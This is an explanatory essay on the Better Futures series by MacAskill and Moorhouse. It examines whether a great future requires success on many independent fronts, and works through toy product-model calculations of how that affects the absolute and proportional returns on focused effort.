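# Does a great future need progress on many fronts at once, and what does that do to the returns on focused effort?

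## The question and the ideas it rests on

Most writing on the ethics of the long-term future is about the risk of human extinction or another catastrophe that would leave almost nothing of value. A smaller, newer literature is about how good the future would be if humanity survives. Forethought, a research group, published a series of essays on this question in August 2025. In the first, *Introducing Better Futures* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill argued that a surviving civilisation would probably fall far short of what it could achieve, and that improving such futures deserves roughly as much priority as preventing catastrophe. Part of his argument is that a very good future needs many separate things to go right together. This could suggest that any one person's work can accomplish little.

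*No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) uses the term "common-sense utopia" for a future like the following. A hundred billion people live happily and are free to do nearly anything that harms nobody else. Bargaining has replaced war, the natural world has recovered, and science advances without putting anyone in danger. But such a society might also run enormous numbers of digital minds, which its laws treat as software that owners may use as they please. The human citizens would be content and see nothing wrong. If those minds matter morally and far outnumber the humans, this one mistake would lose most of the good that the society could have produced. That would be true even if the minds didn't suffer, as long as their lives were much worse than they could have been.

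Suppose someone alive today thinks she can use her one career to improve the odds that a rich and peaceful future society treats digital minds well. She can't also work on how large the population should be, who gets the resources of other star systems, or the other questions such a society could get wrong. If she succeeds but the society fails on one of those questions, has her work done much good?

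### Two claims

The worry about her career runs two claims together:

- **A.** A very good future needs many things to go right at once.
- **B.** Therefore effort on any single one of them returns little.

Moorhouse and MacAskill defend A. The researcher Carl Shulman argued for something close to B in August 2025, in a comment on *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, a summary of their essay. He wrote that if the future is so fragile, improving one part of it will still leave many other parts wrong, and the outcome "will again be an extreme failure". He concluded that the futures worth working on are mostly the sturdier ones, where things tend to go right unless something disrupts them.

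A can be true while B is false. Suppose that a great future depends on ten separate things going well, which we can call fronts, and that nine are already on course. Nearly all the value of the future then depends on the tenth, and a person who can improve it has found some of the most valuable work there is. Her work would be futile if the other nine were likely to fail, but that is a further assumption, which doesn't follow from the number of fronts. To get from A to B, one must also assume something about how the fronts combine, and that work on one doesn't affect the others.

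Some readers accept A and draw nearly the opposite of B. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, a critical post on the series, supposes that there are hundreds of fronts, so the average future might be worth something like 10⁻²⁰ of a near-best one. The post concludes that work on the quality of the future is probably more important than work on survival, even if progress is extremely hard. This inference is too quick, because an enormous shortfall means there is a lot to gain in total but doesn't show how much of it one person's work would recover, which is what Shulman doubted.

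A concerns how many conditions a great future has to meet. It is not a forecast of whether people will meet them, and they may do so on purpose. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) compares this to powered flight. Very few ways of shaping metal produce a machine that flies, but aircraft are common because engineers aimed for those few.

### A scale for the value of futures

Phrases like "most of the value" need a unit, and there is no obvious one for the worth of a whole future. Moorhouse and MacAskill use gambles to define one. They give extinction the value 0 and a best feasible future, roughly the best that humanity could realistically hope for, the value 1. The value of another future is the probability *p* at which having that future for certain is as good as a gamble that yields the best feasible future with probability *p* and extinction otherwise.

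The most common test is whether a future is worth less than half as much as a eutopia (a near-best future). It is if a 50–50 gamble between eutopia and extinction is better than having that future for certain.

| Term | Definition | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Humanity dies out soon and leaves no morally valuable successor | 0 |
| Mostly-great future | At least half as good as a best feasible future | 0.5 or more |
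| Eutopia | At least nine-tenths as good as a best feasible future | 0.9 or more |
| Best feasible future | The 99.99th percentile of how well things could go | 1 |

The thresholds are just convenient labels. Going from 0.1 to 0.2 is worth exactly as much as going from 0.45 to 0.55, though only the second change crosses a threshold in the table. The scale also continues past 1, since one future in ten thousand would be better still. A commenter on the summary asked whether those rare futures might matter. On an extreme enough moral view, they could account for most of the value at stake, which would make 1 an awkward place for the scale's upper mark.

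The method implies that if common-sense utopia is worth less than half of what is feasible, one should hope for a gamble with a 60% chance of eutopia and a 40% chance of extinction over a guarantee of common-sense utopia. Moorhouse and MacAskill concede that this isn't intuitive, and anyone who finds it hard to accept has a reason to place common-sense utopia higher on the scale. MacAskill's *Better Futures* (2025), the collected edition of the essays, points out in a note that a person can think one prospect better than another and still think it very wrong to run such a risk on other people's behalf.

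The construction rests on a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Their theorem concerns the preferences of an individual, and the essays apply it to judgements of which prospects are better overall. Those judgements must meet four conditions:

- *Completeness:* of any two prospects, one is better or they are equally good.
- *Transitivity:* if the first is better than the second and the second better than the third, the first is better than the third.
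- *Continuity:* if one prospect lies between two others, some gamble between those two is exactly as good as it.
- *Independence:* mixing two prospects with the same third one, in the same proportion, does not change which is better.

The scale does not fit a view on which some futures cannot be compared, because that view breaks the first condition, but it fits many others. One can accept the scale without believing that people must always produce the best outcome and, as MacAskill notes, without believing in objective moral facts. Someone who rejects such facts can read "value" as what she would prefer after ideal reflection.

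The bottom of the scale needs care too. A commenter on the summary observed that extinction could come violently next year or gently after a billion pleasant years, and these can hardly both be worth 0. MacAskill agreed that the definition should at least have said "near-term extinction". Some futures would also be worse than extinction, such as one that spreads suffering on a vast scale. The gamble method can give these negative values, but a model that scores every front from 0 to 1 and multiplies the scores cannot. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* calls this a major mistake, and the model is certainly incomplete as a description of everything that could happen. It suits the narrower question of how much better a future that is already worth having could become.

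Where a future falls on the scale depends on the moral view used to judge it. In one illustration, Moorhouse and MacAskill give common-sense utopia 0.0001 on a view with no upper limit on value, and 0.8 on a view with one. The scale sets each view's own best feasible future at 1, but a 1 on the first view need not be as much value as a 1 on the second. MacAskill warns against assuming that it is in his reply to Shulman. Comparing a fragile future with a sturdy one is fairly safe when the two differ in what people will do, but much less safe when they differ in which moral theory is correct.

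### Expected value and the return on effort

Nobody knows which future will come about, so the quantity to improve is expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Comparisons between gambles define the value scale and already reflect attitudes to risk, so ranking prospects by expected value needs no further assumption about those attitudes.

MacAskill gives an example with figures close to his own views. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century, and the expected value of the future if it survives is 0.1. The overall expected value is then 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.08. Survival multiplies the value of the future almost entirely by definition, since a future without survivors counts as 0. A further claim is that fronts *within* a surviving civilisation also multiply, so that bad treatment of digital minds, for example, reduces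 the value of everything else. This is a substantive claim about value, and one can reject it while accepting the calculation above.

A person choosing where to work needs to know how much her work would add to what others will do anyway. This is the marginal effect of effort, and it can be smaller on a very important front than on a modest one. It depends on how far one more unit of effort moves the front's score and how much the value of the future changes when that score moves.

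If a future's value is the product of its scores on two fronts, and both scores are 0.5, the future is worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If a unit of effort raises one score to 0.6, the future is worth 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. The *absolute return* on that effort is 0.05, or 5% of the value of a best feasible future. The *proportional return* is 20%, because 0.05 is a fifth of the 0.25 that the future would otherwise have been worth.

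Now suppose the second front does badly and scores 0.1. The same effort raises the future's score from 0.05 to 0.06. The proportional return is still 20%, but the absolute return has dropped to 0.01. So in this small model, whether failure on other fronts makes focused work nearly worthless depends on whether B is about absolute or proportional returns.

If a person knows what kind of future she is in, it doesn't matter whether she compares absolute or proportional returns. All her options start from the same baseline, so the one with the largest absolute return also has the largest proportional return. The two measures can rank options differently when she compares possible worlds with different baselines. Shulman grants that it may be easier to multiply the value of the future by ten in a very fragile world. But if that raises the value from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁹, the absolute gain is less than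 a billionth. In a world already on track for 0.5, a 1% improvement adds 0.005, over five million times as much. Expected value is the sum of absolute gains weighted by their probabilities, so a large proportional gain on a tiny baseline adds very little to it.

Absolute returns can favour the front that is in worse shape, though. In MacAskill's example, adding one percentage point to the chance of survival raises the expected value from 0.08 to 0.081, while adding one percentage point to the value given survival raises it to 0.088. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) calculates that the second gain is eight times the first. When two factors multiply, the gain from adding a point to one is proportional to the other, so adding a point to the lower factor gains more, provided that a point takes the same effort on both.

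Forethought prefers a different measure, the gain from removing a fixed percentage of the shortfall. Removing 1% of the risk of not surviving (from 20% to 19.8%) adds 0.0002 to the expected value. Removing 1% of the shortfall in quality (from 0.9 to 0.891) adds 0.0072, or 36 times as much. This measure uses a proportion of what is missing, whereas the proportional return above uses a proportion of the value already expected, so the two can give very different impressions of the same work. The figure of 36 is not enough to compare careers, since closing 1% of the larger gap may take far more effort. Forethought roughly guesses that work on quality is 10 to 100 times less tractable than work on survival, but that it is also more neglected, which approximately cancels this out.

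### Two pictures of a narrow target

Moorhouse and MacAskill draw on two rival pictures of how a future that looks wonderful could still miss most of what was possible. In the product model, the value of the future is its scores on all the fronts multiplied together, so one very low score ruins the result however high the others are. In the other picture, a few uses of resources are so much better than the rest that they hold most of the achievable value, and a future that devotes its resources to anything else captures little of it. If the first picture is right, someone deciding how to use her one career would need to know how the other fronts are likely to go. If the second is right, she would need to know how much of the future's resources will go to those few best uses, and whether she can increase that share.

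## Why a great future might depend on many things at once

Moorhouse and MacAskill first use history to support claim A, that a very good future needs many things to go right at once. Since the rise of farming, most people have lived in societies with some mix of slavery, the subjugation of women, cruel punishments and ranks fixed at birth. Often even the people who suffered under these arrangements didn't find them obviously wrong. The arrangements came from the moral beliefs of the time rather than a lack of resources, so getting richer would not have been enough to end them.

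Moorhouse and MacAskill borrow the phrase "moral catastrophe" from the philosopher Evan Williams and apply it to any very large loss of value, even if few people are responsible for it. They think the present is a moral catastrophe too, because tens of billions of farmed animals live in misery every year, and this suffering may cancel most or all of the gains in human wellbeing over the last few centuries.

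Someone who cares little about animals can reach the same conclusion for other reasons. An opponent of abortion can point to over 70 million abortions a year, more than a hundred times the number of homicides. A cosmopolitan, who gives foreigners as much weight as compatriots, sees millions of children die each year of easily preventable diseases. On many religious views, most of humanity follows the wrong faith. These people need to think only that one flaw has deprived today's society of much of its potential value, not that the world is getting worse or that extinction would be better.

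### How a common-sense utopia could fall short

Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that common-sense utopia, the rich, free and peaceful society described earlier, could still go badly wrong on questions that neither wealth nor freedom settles. They use this example to test "easygoing liberalism", their name for the view that abundance and the freedom to live as one likes are enough for a mostly-great future.

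One of these is how big the future should be. A galaxy full of flourishing lives could be worth billions of times more than a civilisation around one star. But the people around that star would gain nothing from settling the galaxy, so perhaps nobody would push for it or feel that anything was missing.

A great future may also depend on getting right what makes a life go well. Hedonists think that only conscious experience matters. Objective-list theorists also value knowledge, friendship and the appreciation of beauty, while preference theorists think that what matters is getting what one wants. This disagreement makes little practical difference today, because money, health and education help people on all three theories. But a civilisation that could design new kinds of mind would have to choose which kinds of life to create. It might fill the future with beings in constant bliss who know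 nobody and learn nothing. A hedonist could see this as the best possible use of resources, while an objective-list theorist would see it as almost worthless. If the civilisation chose lives of friendship, striving and art instead, the hedonist would see an enormous waste.

The resources of other star systems raise a similar problem, and the first settlers might decide it permanently, because they could capture nearly everything that will ever be within reach. If the first to arrive can keep what they find, a few people may end up owning most of it. If everyone alive gets an equal share and can't easily trade, much of it will go to people who waste it or do harm with it. Leaving most of space untouched would lose most of the possible value if a planet of flourishing lives is better than a barren rock, though on some environmentalist and suffering-focused views it would be the only good outcome.

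A free society might let some suffering continue because ending it would mean overriding people's choices. If suffering matters far more than happiness, this remaining suffering could make the future much worse. But a society so worried about moral error that it became overbearing would lose the freedom and openness it needs for further progress.

Moorhouse and MacAskill list many more ways to go wrong, and expect others nobody has thought of. A society might ban the most valuable goods as unnatural. It might permanently adopt its current values without first reflecting on them. Or it might discount the value of future lives when it shouldn't. At 2% a year, a good life 500 years from now counts for about one twenty-thousandth of the same life today, so the society would use up resources that could have done far more good later.

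### Why there is often no safe choice

Moorhouse and MacAskill think these questions often have no answer that is acceptable on every reasonable moral view, so a cautious society can't simply choose an answer that all those views accept. Population ethics, the study of how to compare populations of different sizes, is a good example.

Suppose a society has enough resources for either a billion lives with a welfare of 100 each or a trillion lives with a welfare of 1 each. On the *total view*, the value of a population is the sum of everyone's welfare. On a *critical-level view*, only welfare above some threshold adds value, and a life below the threshold subtracts value even if the person living it is glad to be alive. With a threshold of 2, the two views rank the options in opposite ways:

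| Use of the resources | Total view (billions) | Critical-level view (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| A billion lives at 100 | 100 | 98 |
| A trillion lives at 1 | 1,000 | −1,000 |
| Half the resources on each | 550 | −451 |

The small population loses nine-tenths of the available value on the total view, and the large one is much worse than nothing on the critical-level view. Dividing the resources equally doesn't help, because on the critical-level view the 500 billion lives below the threshold outweigh everything else. These numbers are invented. If welfare fell more slowly as the population grew, some middle-sized population might do well on both views, but such a compromise isn't guaranteed to exist.

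The length of lives creates the same conflict. If extra years add less and less value to a life, the total view favours many short lives over a few very long ones. On a critical-level view, a happy but very short life may fall below the threshold, so a future full of such lives could have negative value.

Apart from the loss of welfare already described, treating digital minds as software that people own may be wrong in itself, even if they enjoy their lives and want to do their work. Switching them off may also be a kind of death.

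Suppose society gives digital minds full rights, including the vote. They could multiply much faster than humans, so they would soon be a large majority and eventually control most of how society runs. If something about human values is distinctively important, society could then lose almost everything worthwhile.

A compromise would be to protect digital minds' welfare but not let them vote. That would leave a small human minority ruling over everyone else, which would be a disaster if such inequality is unjust in itself. Society could also avoid wronging digital minds by never creating them, but on the total view it would then give up most of the good lives that its resources could have supported.

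### One flaw in an otherwise good life

A single mistake could make the future much less valuable, even if everything else goes well. Moorhouse and MacAskill explain this by comparing the future to a person's life. Someone with good friends, satisfying work and plenty of money might have severe chronic pain. Only that problem keeps her from the best kind of life available today, but her wellbeing may be closer to that of a person with a middling life than to that of someone for whom everything goes well.

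The product model applies the same idea to the future. On the total view, for example, the number of lives is multiplied by their average quality, so a vast civilisation of the wrong kind of being is worth almost nothing. Small shortfalls also build up when factors multiply. Brobin (2026) notes in *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"* that ten factors at 0.9 give only 0.35.

The factors needn't include size. A future of happy, free people who are all copies of one another might fall far short of ideal, and so might a future of many different kinds of happy beings who have no freedom. In Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), MacAskill explains why most theories of population ethics favour the copies. His argument starts with a world of many different, very good lives. Raising every life to the level of the best one improves the world. Replacing everyone with copies of the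 person who was best off at the start then leaves every level of welfare unchanged. If only those levels matter, the world of copies is as good as the improved world and better than the original. Someone who values variety for its own sake will see a great loss here, but on most existing theories variety wastes resources.

The chronic pain example is better evidence that one flaw can do a lot of harm than that the factors multiply. If we added up the parts of a life and gave pain a large negative weight, she would also get a middling score. But multiplication further implies that her friendships and work add less to her life while she is in pain than they would if she were well. That seems true of severe pain, which makes it hard to enjoy anything. It is less clear that a badly governed galaxy makes flourishing lives in another galaxy worth any less.

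Moorhouse and MacAskill also give a more hopeful version of the example, in which someone develops a fast and effective cure for the pain. The patient's life is still going badly, but a nearly ideal life is now easy to reach. Similarly, a future could be missing most of its value because of one flaw that people can fix.

### Fussy and easygoing moral views

Moorhouse and MacAskill also argue for a narrow target without relying on a list of things that could go wrong. They consider all the futures that could follow if humanity survives but nobody tries harder than people do today to bring about the best outcome. A moral view is *fussy* if mostly-great futures, by its standards, are very unlikely among them (a probability below 1%, say). The more likely they are, the more *easygoing* the view is. They conclude that most plausible views are fussy.

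On a *linear* view, such as total utilitarianism, doubling a civilisation's resources doubles the value it can achieve, with no upper limit. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that about 20 billion galaxies are within humanity's reach, so an ideal society that used only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of the possible value. On this view, a mostly-great future has to use most of the resources within reach, and use them in a very particular way, because a few uses may be far better than all the rest.

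Linear views imply that a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is far better than a guarantee of common-sense utopia. Many people find this hard to believe. One way to avoid this implication is to say that value is *bounded*, meaning that it has a ceiling. A bounded view may be easygoing, since a civilisation might get close to the ceiling with a small part of the available resources, but this depends on what the ceiling applies to.

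Suppose the ceiling applies to the value of the whole universe, which is very large, perhaps infinite, and probably contains many other civilisations. Everything humanity could add is then a tiny part of the total. Each additional good thing adds less value as the total approaches the ceiling, but humanity changes the total so little that the last galaxy it settles adds practically as much value as the first. Over the range that humanity can affect, the view is linear, and therefore fussy.

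The ceiling could instead apply to the difference humanity makes. If it is very high, value is again roughly linear over the range people can reach. If it is low enough for a common-sense utopia to reach half of it, the view's implications depend on how it combines good things and bad things.

To see why, take one common-sense utopia around one star as a unit of good, and suppose that each unit closes half of the remaining distance to a ceiling of 1. One unit is worth 0.5, two are worth 0.75, and ten are worth 0.999. Bad things work the same way in the other direction, with a floor of −1. Counting goods and bads *separately* means valuing all the good, valuing all the bad, and adding the results. Counting them *jointly* means subtracting the bad from the good first, and then valuing what is left. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare two civilisations, one of which produces more good but also some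 bad:

| Civilisation | Counted separately | Counted jointly |
|---|---|---|
| 10 units of good, 1 of bad | 0.999 − 0.5 = 0.499 | 0.998 |
| 5 units of good, none of bad | 0.969 | 0.969 |

Counting good and bad separately makes small flaws matter a lot in a large civilisation. *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* puts the threshold at one part in 10²². If a civilisation settles every star within reach and that share of its resources goes to bad things, the bad adds up to about one star system's worth, which is valued at −0.5. All the good together can't be worth more than 1, so the future can't be worth more than 0.5. The same share of today's global wealth, which Moorhouse and MacAskill put at $400 trillion, would be about four millionths of a cent. If bad things weigh more than good things, an even smaller share would have the same effect.

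But the result depends on the civilisation being enormous. With the same numbers, a civilisation around three stars would score 0.88 if nothing in it were bad, and about 0.85 if one part in a hundred were bad. So this kind of view is quite easygoing about small civilisations, but it becomes fussy if survivors spread across the universe, which Moorhouse and MacAskill consider feasible and even likely.

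### The views that escape

That leaves a narrow class of easygoing views, which put a low ceiling on the difference humanity makes and count goods and bads jointly. On these views, even a future with a lot of bad in it can be mostly great, as long as enough good remains after subtracting the bad. Moorhouse and MacAskill think such views have serious drawbacks.

Suppose a million galaxies of good things exactly cancel a million galaxies of bad things. The total is 0, the same as extinction. Adding a single common-sense utopia around one star raises the total to 0.5, so the future counts as mostly great, although almost nothing about it has changed. Moorhouse and MacAskill call this problem "scale tipping".

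A second problem comes from caring about the difference humanity makes rather than about the universe as a whole. Such a view can rank one option above another even when the lower-ranked option is at least as likely to reach every possible level of value for the universe. It is hard to see how that option could be worse.

Very bad futures create a problem for the view whether or not it also sets a floor on how bad a future can be. With a floor, adding more suffering to an already terrible world barely lowers its value. The view could then imply that we should accept a coin toss between adding a vast amount of further suffering and adding enough good to make up for the bad already there. Without a floor, the worst futures are much worse than the best futures are good. A small risk of one of them can then outweigh a much larger chance of a near-best future, so the view may imply that human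 extinction would be better.

A commenter on the summary, OscarD, proposed a version that avoids scale tipping. He multiplied the average welfare of individuals by a function of their number that rises more and more slowly. One extra happy star system then hardly changes the value of a population spread over millions of galaxies. MacAskill agreed that this works, and noted that the economist Yew-Kwang Ng had proposed the simplest view of this type. But he thought the other problems remained, including the tendency to favour extinction, and OscarD accepted that these were important weaknesses.

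MacAskill has since proposed a different bounded view, the Saturation View, developed with the philosopher Christian Tarsney. On this view, the value of a future depends on how much of the range of possible good experiences it contains, and near-copies of the same experience add less and less. As Forethought presents it, the view counts good and bad separately, but the limit applies to each region of similar experiences. One star system's worth of suffering therefore probably wouldn't cancel half the value of a vast and varied civilisation. But a future that repeated a few excellent experiences would miss most of what was possible, so variety becomes one more thing to get right. MacAskill admits that some of the view's implications for very bad worlds are hard to accept.

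### Objections

The number of fronts depends partly on how we divide up the problem. The treatment of digital minds could be one front or three: their legal status, the quality of their lives and their share of political power. Someone who gives every front the same chance of going badly can make the future look much worse just by splitting one front into three.

Splitting one front into two doesn't change the value of the future if the new scores multiply to the old one. For example, a front with a score of 0.5 can become two fronts with scores of about 0.71 each. So we can't find the number of fronts by counting the items on a list. Moorhouse and MacAskill's list also combines the concerns of rival moral views. A hedonist who accepts the total view doesn't think equality or friendship matters in itself, so she has fewer fronts to worry about than the list contains.

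Claim A can still hold, because a few independent ways to lose most of the value are enough to make a great future hard to reach, and the argument about fussy views doesn't depend on the number of fronts. Claim B, that effort on any single front returns little, is more vulnerable. MacAskill replied to Shulman that his objection holds with 100 factors but perhaps not with 5.

Some goods can also make up for others, in which case the value of a future isn't simply the product of how well it does on each front. On a linear view, value adds up across large regions of space, so a badly run galaxy doesn't reduce the value of a well-run one. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that, on a bounded view, a civilisation can compensate for using its resources inefficiently by using more of them, or by getting things right rarely but often enough.

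The best reply is that this only helps if different places make different mistakes. If every settlement has the same laws about digital minds, or builds its society around the same mistaken theory of wellbeing, no region avoids the mistake and makes up for the others. And on a linear view, a future that wastes most of its galaxies can't be mostly great, however well it uses the rest. So the objection is strongest against a bounded view, in a future with a lot of local variety.

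The product model also leaves out futures worse than extinction, and the critical post on the series gives examples. Humanity might spread suffering wild animals across the universe, give digital beings no moral consideration, or punish wrongdoers far too harshly. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, a question-and-answer session on the series, Moorhouse said that he and MacAskill left such futures out to focus on how to make good futures better, not because they think them very unlikely or worth ignoring.

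That is a fair reason for a narrower essay, but it doesn't fix the model. A better model would let only one factor be negative, such as the average quality of lives, and treat the others as multipliers. If every factor could be negative, two negative scores would multiply to a positive one. In the better model, a population a thousand times larger makes a good future a thousand times better or a bad one a thousand times worse. This supports claim A, since there is even more to lose from getting quality wrong. But it also means progress on one front can do harm while another is going badly. The critical post draws the same conclusion about efforts to increase humanity's power.

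Finally, a future can be wonderful, with real joy, freedom and discovery, and still be worth only a tiny fraction of the maximum. Moorhouse warned in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* that a very low score makes a future sound barren, even though it could be far better than the world today. This is compatible with claim A, which is about how much better things could be.

But the feeling that common-sense utopia is wonderful is also some evidence against fussy views. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit in *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* that they would intuitively much prefer a guaranteed common-sense utopia to a 10% chance of a best-case future and a 90% chance of extinction. They think the intuition is mistaken, and suggest it comes from something like the hedonic treadmill, the way people get used to improvements in their lives and start to want more. On this account, once people had lived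 in a future that looks nearly perfect to us, they would notice how much better it could still be.

This explanation isn't decisive, because people who get used to a good life may be undervaluing what they have rather than seeing real room for improvement. Anyone who trusts the original intuition can keep an easygoing view, but then has to accept scale tipping or find a version of the view that avoids it, and still has to explain why extinction wouldn't be better than a small risk of a terrible future.

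## What effort on one front buys when the fronts multiply

Claim A leaves open how much a gain on one front adds to the value of the whole future. The product model gives an exact answer, and Moorhouse and MacAskill use a toy version that is simple enough to work through by hand. A future has N fronts, with scores x₁, x₂ and so on, and its value is

V = x₁ × x₂ × … × x_N

Each score is a random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The scores are independent, so knowing the score on one front doesn't help predict the others.

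### How quickly the value shrinks

The average score on each front is 0.5. For independent numbers, the average of the product equals the product of the averages, so the average value of V is 0.5ᴺ. Each additional front halves the average value of V.

In a note, Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest picturing V as the size of a shape. With one front, V is the length of a line, with two, the area of a rectangle, and with three, the volume of a box. Each side of the box is on average half as long as a full cube's, but the box fills on average only an eighth of the cube.

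One very low score can reduce the product as much as several middling ones. In one example, six fronts score 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. The average is 0.78, but the product is only 0.021. The product of the five scores other than 0.03 is 0.71.

With five fronts, the average value of V is about 0.03. A future at the 75th percentile scores only 0.034, and one at the 99.9th percentile scores about 0.48. The average is so close to the 75th percentile because the best quarter of futures accounts for about 80% of the total value.

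To find the chance that V exceeds some value *v*, let L be the natural logarithm of 1/*v*. The chance is then

1 − *v* × (1 + L + L²/2! + … + Lᴺ⁻¹/(N−1)!)

For a value of 0.5, L is 0.693. With five fronts, the bracket comes to 1.9985, so the chance that a future gets at least half of a perfect score is about 0.00075, or less than one in a thousand.

| Number of fronts | Average of V | Median of V | Chance that V exceeds 0.5 |
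|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 15% |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.07 | 3.3% |
| 5 | 0.031 | 0.009 | 0.08% |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.00006 | 4 in a billion |

In the toy model, a value of 1 means a perfect score on every front. That is a stricter standard than a best feasible future at the 99.99th percentile (though Moorhouse and MacAskill apply the phrase to the 99.9th in this example). With five fronts, the 99.99th percentile is about 0.64. Rescaling so that this equals 1 multiplies every value by about 1.6 and raises the chance of a mostly-great future from 0.08% to about 0.6%. The rescaling doesn't change which of two efforts does more good, so the figures below keep the toy model's scale.

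These percentiles illustrate the model and are not forecasts. Nobody has measured the scores, and the assumption that each front averages 0.5 is only a convenient starting point. Moorhouse and MacAskill offer one real example of a similar pattern. Individual wealth roughly follows a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of wealth has a bell curve, as we would expect if wealth were the product of many separate advantages. People who do well on every advantage end up hundreds of times richer than people who do well on most. This makes it plausible that social outcomes can multiply, but wealth is a means to other things and tells us little about whether moral value multiplies.

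### What one more unit of effort adds

Return to the person who wants to spend her career on the treatment of digital minds. Let m₁ be the average score on her front, and m₂ to m_N the average scores on the others. Before she does anything, the expected value of the future is m₁ × m₂ × … × m_N. If her work raises m₁ by an amount *d*, then

absolute return = *d* × m₂ × … × m_N

To get the proportional return, we divide this by the expected value before she started. The averages of the other fronts cancel out, which leaves

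proportional return = *d* / m₁

The rectangle shows why the two measures differ. Making one side 20% longer adds a strip that runs the length of the other side. If the other side is short, the strip is small, but the original rectangle was small too, and its area still grows by 20%.

The next table shows what happens when her work raises one front's average from 0.5 to 0.6 and all the other fronts average 0.5.

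| Number of fronts | Expected value before | Expected value after | Absolute return | Proportional return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 20% |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.05 | 20% |
| 5 | 0.03125 | 0.0375 | 0.00625 | 20% |
| 10 | 0.00098 | 0.00117 | 0.0002 | 20% |
| 100 | 8 × 10⁻³¹ | 9.5 × 10⁻³¹ | 1.6 × 10⁻³¹ | 20% |

So claim B, that effort on any single front returns little, is false for proportional returns but true for absolute returns when the other fronts are likely to do badly. The number of other fronts matters only because it affects the product of their averages. If ninety-nine other fronts each average 0.99, she gets 37% of the return she would get if they were all perfect, whereas if four each average 0.5, she gets about 6%.

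A tiny absolute return is not by itself a reason for her to switch to another front, because the return there shrinks in the same way, though one front may still be a better choice than another if their scores are unequal. Nor is it a reason to switch to preventing extinction, because low scores also reduce the value of the future humanity gets if it survives. *The case for trying to make good futures better*, a forum post, argues that work on existential risk (the risk of extinction or a comparable disaster) is worth less if the survivors will probably miss a near-best future anyway.

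Low scores reduce the return on survival work slightly more than the return on hers, because the gain from survival is multiplied by the scores on all five fronts, while the gain from her work is multiplied by the chance of survival and the other four scores. Suppose the five fronts average 0.5 each and the chance of survival is 80%. Adding one percentage point to the chance of survival raises the expected value of the future by 0.01 × 0.03125, or about 0.0003. Adding one point to her front raises it by 0.01 × 0.8 × 0.0625, or 0.0005.

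Claim B matters more when she compares her work with something that doesn't depend on these fronts, such as curing someone's illness this year, which does that person the same good however the far future turns out. If there are a hundred fronts that average 0.5, her work adds less than 10⁻³⁰ of the value of a perfect future, and even an astronomically large future might not make up for that. With five such fronts, she keeps a sixteenth of the return she would have if the others were perfect, which could easily be enough for her work to do more good than the cure. The claim also matters when she compares more fragile futures with sturdier ones, as Shulman does. She then has to decide how much weight to give the possibility of very many fronts.

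### When each front either succeeds or fails

The outlook is worse if partial success is worth nothing. Suppose each of five fronts independently has a 50% chance of success, and the future is worth 1 if all five succeed and 0 otherwise. Only one of the 32 equally likely combinations of success and failure then has any value.

Her work raises the chance of success on her front from 50% to 60%, so it changes the result there in one case out of ten. The other four fronts all succeed in one case out of sixteen. Her work therefore turns a worthless future into a perfect one in one case out of 160, which adds 0.00625 to the expected value, as shown in the table above for five fronts.

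Shulman's worry is easy to understand here, because even when she turns failure into success on her own front, the future still fails fifteen times out of sixteen. But her work raises the chance of a perfect future from 3.1% to 3.75%, an increase of a fifth. Expected value includes the full value of that rare success, even though her work usually achieves nothing. Someone who distrusts very small chances of very large gains might reject this reasoning with a hundred fronts, but here her work has a one in 160 chance of making the difference, which is not that small, and people buy insurance against less likely events.

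With graded scores, her work adds something in almost every future, but most of its value still comes from futures where the other fronts do well. In the toy model with five fronts, about three-quarters of her expected gain comes from the best quarter of outcomes on the other four.

This should affect how she does the work as well as whether she does it. In the comments on *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, MacAskill suggested to Shulman that people could act to make the difference in worlds where society has already got all but one of the factors right. She can't know whether she is in such a world, but she can choose work that would succeed there. For example, she might study which laws a fair and thoughtful society would need to treat digital minds well. A plan that only makes life slightly less bad for them under a permanent dictatorship would add much less in the product model, because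 political freedom, another of the fronts, has already failed. The model seems too harsh here, since relieving those minds' suffering would matter a great deal to them, and a model without negative scores can't count that properly.

### Whether to spread the effort

If every front has to go well, it may seem better to do a little on each. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, the series' essay on practical steps, gives an argument for this in a note. In the toy model, all fronts have the same average. If a fixed amount of improvement is divided among them, it does the most good when each front gets the same share, because the product of several factors is largest, when their sum is fixed, if the factors are equal.

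Spreading improvement evenly across equal fronts raises the expected value more than concentrating it on one, but the size of the advantage depends on how much improvement there is to distribute. With five fronts at 0.5, the expected value is 0.5⁵ = 0.03125. A total improvement of 0.1 raises it to 0.6 × 0.5⁴ = 0.0375 if it all goes to one front, and to 0.52⁵ = 0.0380 if each front gets 0.02, so spreading produces a gain about 8% larger. With a total improvement of 0.5, raising one front to 1 gives 0.0625, while raising all five to 0.6 gives 0.0778, a gain almost 50% larger.

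The advantage comes from the way the improvements multiply each other. With just two fronts at 0.5, raising one by *a* and the other by *b* gives

(0.5 + *a*) × (0.5 + *b*) = 0.25 + 0.5 × (*a* + *b*) + *a* × *b*

The middle term depends only on the total improvement, so it stays the same however we divide that total between fronts. Spreading the improvement increases only the last term, and if *a* and *b* are both small, their product is much smaller. With five fronts and a total improvement of 0.01, the gain from spreading is only 0.8% larger than the gain from focusing on one front. Even a total of 0.01 would be an extraordinary achievement for one person, since it means moving a civilisation-wide front by a hundredth of its whole range.

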